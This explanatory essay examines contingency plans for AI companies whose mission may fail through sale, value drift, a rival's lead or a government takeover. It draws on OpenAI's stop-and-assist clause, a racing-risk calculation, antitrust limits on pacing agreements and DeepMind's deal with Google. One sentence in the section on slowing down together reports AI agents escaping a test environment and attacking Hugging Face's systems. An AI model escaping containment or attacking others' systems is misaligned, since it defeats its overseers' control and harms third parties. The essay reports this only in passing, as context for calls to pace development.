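# Contingency plans for AI companies whose mission is compromised

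## What is a contingency plan for an AI company, and what should trigger it?

Several frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are at or near the most capable level of the day, say they serve a public mission as well as making money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both say they want advanced AI to benefit humanity, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes its mission in similar terms. All three are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company's public mission can fail for reasons that have little to do with the technology. The founders may drift away from it, a buyer may acquire the company, a government may take control, or a rival may get so far ahead that the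 company's own caution stops mattering. A contingency plan is a decision the company makes in advance about such an event.

Suppose a company's founders left a larger laboratory to build AI safely, and raised money from investors who liked the mission but also expected a return. Six years later, a cloud-computing firm offers to buy the company for twice its value at the last funding round. The buyer promises to keep the safety team but wants a new model every three months, which the team thinks is too fast for proper testing. Most shareholders want to accept, including many employees.

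Now suppose that three years earlier, before any buyer had appeared, the company had adopted a rule. If anyone offered to buy more than half of its voting shares, the company would refuse unless the buyer signed a contract to keep the company's testing standards, and three outsiders who owned no shares would judge whether the contract was good enough. The offer is the trigger, the event that brings the plan into force. The response is to refuse the offer unless the buyer signs the contract. The three outsiders are the decider, the body that judges whether the trigger has occurred and orders the response.

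If a plan doesn't say who decides, the decision falls by default to the chief executive, who in this case may be the largest individual seller. The trigger also needs careful wording, because a cloud firm could get nearly everything it wanted by hiring most of the staff and licensing the models, without buying any shares or triggering the rule above.

### Who can accept or refuse the offer

Whether those three outsiders have any real power depends on company law. American law matters most here, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

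Shareholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders duties to inform themselves before they decide and not to put their own interests first. The board normally has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so it can block a merger that shareholders want, at least until they elect a different board.

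The certificate of incorporation is the corporation's legal founding document, which the founders file with a state. Lawyers often call it a charter, but it is unrelated to the OpenAI Charter. It sets out which classes of shares exist and how many votes each share carries. Founders sometimes hold shares with ten votes each, some investors hold shares with none, and one class may carry the right to elect particular directors, so a person who owns a small part of the company's value can control who sits on its board. Changing the certificate normally requires both a board resolution and a shareholder vote, so a plan written into it is harder to change than a policy on the company's website, which the chief executive can have rewritten quickly.

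Founders who want the mission to carry legal weight have two common options. They can put the business under the control of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and whose directors answer to its charitable purpose. Or they can form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A commenter on *there should be more alignment driven startups*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, thought every purpose-driven company should be a public benefit corporation, because that makes the wider considerations legally explicit from the start.

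Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has worried that shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable model that could cause a global catastrophe. American courts give directors a lot of room in ordinary business decisions, so such a suit could well fail. But directors may still act as though it would succeed, because they fear being sued.

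For the imaginary company, public benefit status would allow the board to weigh the mission against the price and reject the offer, but would not require a rejection. The duty to "balance" leaves the weighing to the directors. How well the purpose is protected also depends on who can amend it and who can enforce it.

### Why a company would decide beforehand

When the offer arrives, the people who must answer it face different incentives than they did three years earlier. Their shares now have a price, the buyer may have offered the chief executive a senior post, and a director who votes no will have to explain to several hundred colleagues why they are not getting paid. These incentives can change the decision even if everyone is honest. Each person can find a respectable argument for the sale, such as that the buyer has more computing power, which means more safety research. The argument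 may even be right, but they would probably find it persuasive even if it were wrong.

People who watch the AI companies make much the same complaint. In *evhub's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic asked readers what the company should be doing differently. One contributor replied that a workplace influences its staff in ways that are hard to notice or avoid, even when they are sincerely trying to work on what matters for safety. Another expected the pressure to affect technical judgements too. If a company may proceed only when the estimated risk is below a threshold, its staff will feel a strong pull towards estimates below it. These are opinions, and neither contributor offered a worked case, but the second reply should concern planners. Self-interest can distort the judgement of whether a trigger has occurred, so a plan can fail without anyone refusing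 to carry it out.

The standard illustration of a remedy is the story of Ulysses and the mast. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors onto the rocks, but he knew the song would make him want to steer towards them. So he had his crew tie him to the mast and stop their own ears with wax, and he told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. This is pre-commitment, which means taking a step now that makes it hard or impossible to choose differently later. The wax matters at least as much as the rope, because the crew could do their job only as long as they could not hear the song. A decision-maker who stands to gain from the sale is exposed to temptation in the way the crew would have been without the wax.

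The comparison with Ulysses makes companies seem better informed than they are. He knew exactly which danger was coming and roughly when it would be over, but a company writing a rule about its own sale does not know who the buyer will be, or whether by then the alternative to selling will be bankruptcy.

Karnofsky raised this difficulty in the advice he gave AI companies soon after ChatGPT appeared. He thought it was not too early for them to plan how they would handle various high-stakes situations. He also wanted them to practice on the hard decisions they already face, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough or release a product that might add to the hype, and he suggested using advisory boards and internal task forces. He said they should prepare employees and investors for the possibility that the company would one day do something good for the world but bad for its profits.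 He also recommended making public or internal commitments about difficult situations, such as how they would determine that more powerful models had become too dangerous to build. But he thought these commitments should generally be non-binding, since nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. He hoped that an earlier promise would still make the right choice more likely when profit conflicted with humanity's interest.

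Karnofsky has a personal stake in this advice. He disclosed at the time that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic, and Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, wrote that his wife's position as co-founder and president made it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he worked. Non-binding commitments are also the easiest for companies to accept. His reason for preferring them is still good, but it holds much better for some events than for others. Nobody can list in advance every way a model might be dangerous. The case for a binding rule looks considerably stronger for an offer to buy a majority of the voting shares, which is a narrow event that lawyers define routinely.

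### Which events, and which responses

The most explicit public list of events and responses is an informal one, which Justin Shovelain posted as a reply to Hubinger. It appears in *All of JustinShovelain's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's record of what he has written there, and it was online by 4 April 2025. Shovelain describes himself as a co-founder of Convergence, an organisation that researches long-term strategy, and he had used the list in advising startups on AI safety. It is a set of notes, with no argument attached to most of the entries. Under "triggering events" he paired the following:

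| Event | Responses on the checklist |
|---|---|
| The company gets very big | A windfall clause (a promise to share out extreme profits) |
| Another party buys the company | An ethics board; restrictions on a potential sale |
| Value drift | New board and chief executive; shutdown; more resources for safety; a new company; the ethics board takes charge; a monitoring system; "some sort of line in the sand" |
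| Dangerous AGI is feasible before AI safety is | Shutdown, or a pivot to sub-AGI research and products |
| A hostile government tries to take over | Shutdown, or a move to another country |

Value drift here means that a company's leaders or owners gradually depart from the mission they declared. An ethics board is separate from the board of directors and reviews or vetoes decisions on ethical grounds. Sub-AGI products are systems that a company deliberately keeps well short of general intelligence.

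Shovelain's table has no entry for a rival taking the lead, although earlier in the same comment he listed "another AGI company takes a clear lead" among the things Anthropic should have explicit ways to handle, and he asked for enforceable agreements to pool resources instead of racing. The best-known response to a rival's lead is the older stop-and-assist clause in the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it.

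Only one suggestion in the checklist, putting the ethics board in charge, names a body that would act, and someone else would still have to judge that the company had drifted. Other contributors to evhub's thread came closer to a full plan. Olli Järviniemi asked Anthropic to write plans, run drills where they make sense, and publish the plans or at least get outside comments on them. His example scenarios included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and credible claims by a competitor that its AI gave it a decisive advantage. Another contributor wanted a comprehensive plan for pausing development, covering who would make the decision and on what basis, what would then happen to operations, and how the company would fund itself during the pause.

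*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is more specific about authority, though it concerns a single centralised project rather than a private company. It proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model. A separate division would prepare detailed responses to events such as threats of military action or an adversary's development of AGI. A private company cannot ask Congress to empower its ethics board, so it has to give its decision-maker the necessary authority through share classes, contracts and its certificate of incorporation.

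The events in the table also differ greatly in how well they would work as triggers. A sale has documents and a date. An attempted government takeover will often have them too, although an official who privately pressures a chief executive leaves neither. The company's own researchers may disagree for years about the technical question of whether dangerous AGI has become feasible before the means of making it safe.

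Value drift is the hardest trigger to detect, because it happens slowly and the people best placed to notice it are drifting themselves. One option is to use an observable event that tends to accompany drift, such as the board proposing to change the stated purpose in the certificate of incorporation, or safety spending falling below a fixed share. Shovelain wanted Anthropic to put on the order of more than 10% of its capital into AGI safety and governance, and a figure like that could serve as the threshold. A company could still get around it by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

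So it seems sensible to match the severity of the response to the clarity of the trigger. A fall in safety spending could reasonably prompt an inquiry by outsiders with access to the company's records, but it would be a poor reason to shut the company down automatically. Drastic responses need triggers that a hostile lawyer could not easily dispute, and few of the events on the checklist already have one.

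### How these plans differ from safety frameworks

Most large American AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if their models reach certain levels of dangerous capability. If a model's test results cross a threshold, the company must add safeguards. According to a late 2025 index of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta all included a commitment to pause development or deployment if safeguards could not keep up with the risks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had thresholds that called for stronger safeguards.

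Selling the imaginary company would not trigger a framework based on capability thresholds, because the model would be as dangerous after the sale as before and its test results would not change. Frameworks are also written on the assumption that the people applying them will still want to. Anthropic's policy gave oversight to a Responsible Scaling Officer and the board, which is reasonable for questions about a model. But if the question is whether the company has abandoned its mission, the board may be part of the problem, and a buyer would replace it anyway. Frameworks and contingency plans overlap on one item on Shovelain's list, the arrival of dangerous AGI before anyone can make it safe. In that case, a framework could supply the trigger and a contingency plan the response.

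On the technical question, the index found little that amounted to a plan at the eight companies it covered. It found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for keeping AGI under control or aligned with human intentions, though it credited all three with regularly updating their research and planning. It found no strategy for existential safety (preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) at Meta or xAI, though both had begun to engage with the subject, and no public policy on existential risk at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai told the institute that it was still developing one. None of the eight had published a safety plan with numerical estimates of the chance of failure. The index did not examine what any of them would do if the company were sold, a government took it over or its leaders changed their minds. Companies may have good reasons to keep some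 of these plans private, and a private plan can still guide the people who wrote it, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a plan they have not seen.

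## What should a company do when a rival takes the lead?

In the stop-and-assist clause of its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. This promise makes sense only for a company that would count another's success as its own, and OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

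### The stop-and-assist clause

"Value-aligned" presumably means that the other project also wants AGI to benefit everyone. Almost every AI company claims to want this, but the term could still exclude some projects, such as a military laboratory that tests its models carefully but builds them for one country's advantage.

"Safety-conscious" is harder to interpret because it could be a relative or an absolute standard. Some company will usually be more careful than most of the field, but perhaps none is careful enough to be trusted with AGI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. An OpenAI executive who wanted to stay in the race could apply that judgement to every rival in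 good faith.

OpenAI's promise takes effect when a rival "comes close" to building AGI. OpenAI added that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is more specific than most contingency plans, but OpenAI gave it only as an example, and applying it requires forecasting research that the rival keeps secret. Two companies can also meet the condition at once. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI after the company's latest results. The same month, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, citing its profits and upcoming stock-market listing. The promise applies only if the rival gets close before OpenAI does, so OpenAI could escape it by choosing a measure on which it leads.

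OpenAI also didn't say who would decide. The chief executive, the board or the staff, by a vote, could each claim that role. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, by contrast, gave an expert panel the task of verifying any claim to have reached AGI. OpenAI left the details of what it would do to "case-by-case agreements". "Stop competing" might mean ending the training of new frontier models, or it might mean taking ChatGPT off the market. "Assisting" might mean handing over staff and computing power, or just giving advice. The rival would have to agree to any arrangement, and it might not want the help.

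For some years OpenAI cited the clause as evidence of its good intentions. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented it as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome, alongside a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit. But *Our principles*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 26 April 2026, has no such clause. Desmarais compared the two documents for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and noticed the omission. In the closest passage of the new text, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, which a company can do while continuing to compete.

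Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why this principle was gone. He neither withdrew nor mentioned the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. OpenAI therefore had two statements of its principles online, one with this principle and one without it, and it is unclear from either which takes precedence.

OpenAI's later writing moves further from the idea of stepping aside. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They wanted a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. They also wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence,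 which companies could relax as safety measures improved, and they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. This position may well be defensible, but it differs from the 2018 promise. Keeping that promise would leave the leading project with one fewer serious competitor, which is close to what the essay warns against.

### When stepping aside makes sense

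A small calculation shows what the 2018 promise depends on. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Companies A and B are racing to build AGI, and A has a chance *p* of winning. If nobody has to hurry, AGI turns out safe with probability *a* when A builds it and *b* when B does. Racing lowers both probabilities by *r*, because each company cuts its testing short. If A races, the chance of a safe outcome is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *r*. If A steps aside, B wins without hurrying and the chance is *b*. Stepping aside is therefore better when

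*p*(*a* − *b*) < *r*.

The left side is the good A does by competing, which is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage. The right side is the harm the race does. The table uses *a* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.10 throughout.

| Situation | Safe outcome if A races | Safe outcome if A steps aside | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, nearly as careful (*p* = 0.5, *b* = 0.65) | 57.5% | 65% | Step aside |
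| The same, but other companies keep racing and A's exit removes only a fifth of the racing cost | 57.5% | 57% | Race, narrowly |
| One careless rival (*p* = 0.5, *b* = 0.30) | 40% | 30% | Race |
| One careless rival, with A far behind (*p* = 0.2, *b* = 0.30) | 28% | 30% | Step aside, narrowly |

In the first case, A should leave even though it is the safer company, because its safety advantage (0.025) is smaller than the damage the race does (0.10). The second case is much closer to the real industry, which has several racers. There, A's exit would reduce the damage by only 0.02, which is less than its safety advantage, so A should stay. This assumes that the other racers are as careful as B. If they are less careful, the case for staying is stronger. But the difference is so small that the second half of OpenAI's promise could reverse the result. If A's engineers went to help B and raised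 its safety odds by one percentage point, A should step aside.

In the last row, a company far behind a careless leader may do more harm by chasing it than the good it can expect to do by winning. This gives some support to a trigger based on how close the rival is to AGI, because A's own chance of winning usually falls as the rival gets closer.

The calculation is also very sensitive to A's estimate of its own safety odds. Suppose that in the first case the true odds are 0.70 but A's staff put them at 0.90. A's apparent advantage is then 0.125, which is greater than 0.10, so A stays in a race it ought to leave. Staff who own shares in A are likely to overestimate its odds, so having outsiders make the estimate would be much safer.

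The example takes the harm from racing as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers an explanation based on a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and its precautions determine the chance of a disaster. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, and so can enmity, meaning how much each team would mind another team's success. Both matter most when taking risks counts for more than skill. The paper also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

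OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause in effect declares low enmity, which makes a race safer in this model. But OpenAI could apply the clause only if it knew how close the rival was, and in the model that kind of knowledge leads teams to cut corners. The model is also limited because its teams can choose how careful to be but cannot leave the race or help each other.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks competition can also improve safety. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and the effect is probably strongest for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily. He also admits that while a leading company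 can do more to raise other companies' standards, its lead speeds up the whole field.

### When the leader is the careless one

The Charter does not cover a rival that is ahead but not safety-conscious. The trailing company can try to overtake the rival, share safety methods with it, ask governments to restrain everyone, or agree with it to slow down. These options have quite different effects in the third row of the table, where racing gives a 40% chance of a safe outcome.

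Suppose A speeds up and raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of a safe outcome rises to 44%. But if B responds, and racing then lowers that chance by 15 percentage points instead of 10, it falls to 39%, slightly lower than before A sped up. Overtaking is also the option that appeals most to a company's investors, and every company can claim to be A. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

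Sharing safety methods looks better on these numbers. If A's published research raises B's safety odds from 0.30 to 0.50, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 40% to 50%, even if B offers nothing in return. *What AI companies should do*, a list of proposals from the blog AI Lab Watch, recommends treating safety research as a public good for this reason. It also notes that some safety research makes models more capable, and that some safety measures work better if their details stay secret. In those cases a company can share privately with other labs and get most of the benefit. The main weakness of sharing is that a careless rival may not use what it receives.

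A joint slowdown that removed the whole racing cost would also bring the figure to 50%. Regulation could in principle do the same while raising the careless company's standards. AI Lab Watch's proposals include informing the US government and persuading it to stop anyone from building wildly superintelligent AI for a while. But the government has to be willing, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Companies also do not always lobby for what they say they want. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

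### The attempt to slow down together

In July 2026 the leading AI labs signed a statement admitting "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

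On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by signs that AI was starting to speed up its own development. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that each company first give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

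Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything. Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea within hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. The governments whose support Amodei needed were hostile. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

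OpenAI later showed some restraint. According to NDTV Profit, it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to improve safety and security, which it said came at a "real competitive cost". It has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so that others can see how fast it is moving. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right about the effect of such information, publishing it could encourage rivals to hurry. Evidence about a company's precautions might have the opposite effect, and embedded evaluators are well placed to supply it. If the same evaluators worked inside two rival companies, they could compare how careful each one was, a judgement that OpenAI's clause did not assign to anyone.

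Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outside access was useful here, but the estimate gives little sign that Anthropic had slowed down by then.

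On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that imposes a similar wait of about 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer and lets the authorities block training or release when a model's safeguards do not match its abilities.

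Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate the 14-day voluntary wait was. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that assumption, Anthropic's voluntary waits add up to 84 days, while the legal waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two Amodei asked for in September. Both totals are probably too high, since researchers can keep using older models while they wait. Even so, nearly all of the benefit depends on a law that does not exist.

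Outsiders also have trouble checking the voluntary part. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observed that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products all autumn. Tech Trenches accepted from the disclosure to investors that Anthropic had delayed something, because a company takes a legal risk when it makes a false statement in a prospectus.

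### What competition law allows

The second part of Amodei's plan needs an agreement between competitors, unlike the evaluators, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay, which were all steps a company could take by itself.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a joint slowdown, explains that courts use two tests. They condemn some agreements, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A court could treat an agreement to build better models more slowly as a limit on output, and the safety argument would then probably fail. Holland & Knight think a court would look much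 more favorably on companies that invested jointly in safety research and each set their own timetable.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In 1978 a professional society argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its engineers to compete on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. European law can also be strict. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust gases. The carmakers had agreed to do less for the public than they could have, while a pacing agreement would aim to do more, but in both cases competitors agree on how fast a technology improves.

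A lawsuit may already be testing the American rules. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but they object to the companies arranging it privately. They still have to prove that an agreement exists, and several chief executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one.

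Amodei acknowledged the problem and suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

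Kanter's point holds for some kinds of cooperation and not for others. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats legally. AI companies could probably share warnings about dangerous model behaviour on the same basis. But that guidance does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is the kind of cooperation that would reduce the harm from racing.

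Competition law also limits how a company can step aside. OpenAI was free to announce in 2018 that it would stop competing in certain circumstances, because it made that promise alone. The "case-by-case agreements" would raise legal problems because one leading company would be arranging with another to stop competing. A merger with the rival would raise them too, since the Clayton Act bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The parties to a large deal must also notify the government and wait before they complete it. Courts sometimes let a failing company sell itself to a competitor, but this exception may not help a company that steps aside on principle, since it may be financially healthy.

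A company that meant to keep such a promise could deal with much of this early. Through its business-review process, the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, but it would remove one large doubt. The company could draft its stop-and-assist agreement now, specifying the scope of the assistance, and submit it for review before any rival is close. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, a company that asks after the trigger may get its answer too late.

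## Can a company prevent or set terms for its own sale?

A company that wants to set terms for its own sale also does better to start early. DeepMind's founders settled their terms before they sold to Google. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (1843 magazine, 2019) that the London laboratory had plenty of cash and did not need a buyer. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. Few AI companies have been better placed to set conditions, so what happened to DeepMind's conditions is good evidence of what a seller can hope for.

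### What Google promised DeepMind

When Google acquired DeepMind, it agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over Google's later contract with the Pentagon, quoted him in Transformer. TIME instead described the promise as covering military and surveillance uses. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which wording is right, how long the promise was meant to last, or who could enforce it.

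Google also agreed to an ethics board, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* mentioned when the sale became public. Details came out five years later. According to Hodson's source, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, that gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it came to exist. In theory, this was close to a complete contingency plan because it named both a trigger (the creation of AGI) and a decision-maker (the board). But it apparently gave the board no control over anything short of AGI, and neither company has said who would judge whether DeepMind had built AGI.

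DeepMind kept the board's membership secret. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential. A source told Hodson that all three founders were members. TIME later reported that the board met only once.

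That meeting probably took place in August 2015 at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The New York Times article *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023) names Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among those present. Four months later both men were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. Court exhibits collected in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* show that in November 2015 Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with "Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". So the ethics board had not reassured Musk, one of the few outsiders who had seen it at work, and some of the people making its decisions had their own interests in the outcome.

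DeepMind's health division had a more open arrangement. Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, set up an Independent Review Panel of outsiders because the division handled hospital patients' records. According to Hodson, one member, Mike Bracken, asked for powers like those of a non-executive director, did not get them, and resigned in December 2017. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the panel on the grounds that its members could speak publicly. In November 2018 Google absorbed the health division, with three days' notice to the partner hospitals. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, but the panel had no power to stop the reorganisation itself.

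Meanwhile DeepMind's managers sought stronger legal protection. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, says they negotiated for years for an independent legal structure to hold their most sensitive research. One idea was to use the kind of structure nonprofits have. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's report, wrote in her book *Supremacy* (2024) that the founders had hoped to make DeepMind a "global interest company" with independent directors on its board.

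Google ended the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Hassabis told staff on a video call that a board of mainly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, sat on that board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join it. DeepMind told The Verge that it still had "operational autonomy", which is much less than the founders had asked for.

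DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with by this stage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was DeepMind's only shareholder, and DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017. Hodson thought Hassabis's main leverage was the loyalty of researchers who might leave with him. But a threat to resign works only if the person is willing to carry it out, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout.

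The military promise weakened over time. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain. Google put DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense, according to TIME. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 asking for a new body to prevent military use. Ibrahim replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance. His reply did not cover what Google's cloud business may sell, whereas the promise Hassabis described covered any technology that came out of DeepMind.

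Google dropped its public pledge against AI weapons in February 2025 and signed a contract with the Pentagon in spring 2026. More than 600 employees opposed the contract in an open letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, says he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language, which went to policy staff and stayed with them until Google signed. He also says the contract has no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI. This is only his side of the story, and he acknowledges that readers cannot check what he says about private conversations. He mentions no ethics board or independent trustee that he could have asked to intervene.

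In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google called this an expanded role. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was losing some of its independence and that Google was partly absorbing it.

### When the board has to take the highest price

DeepMind's owners could choose their buyer and wanted to sell. The board of an American company with many shareholders can find it harder to insist on conditions, because the law may require it to put price first.

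The rule comes from a 1985 fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, a Delaware corporation, as OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are today. Revlon's directors preferred an investment firm, Forstmann Little, to another bidder, Pantry Pride. Forstmann offered $57.25 a share and promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued, whose holders were threatening to sue. The directors agreed to deal only with Forstmann and gave it an option to buy two divisions cheaply if another bidder won. Pantry Pride then offered $58 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court sided with Pantry Pride. It held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for the shareholders and could not favour a bidder for the noteholders' sake.

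If an AI company were in Revlon's position, one buyer might offer $57 a share and a contract to keep the safety team, while another offered $58 and no contract. The directors of an ordinary corporation may legally choose the lower bid because its financing is more certain or the deal is more likely to close, but not because it is better for humanity.

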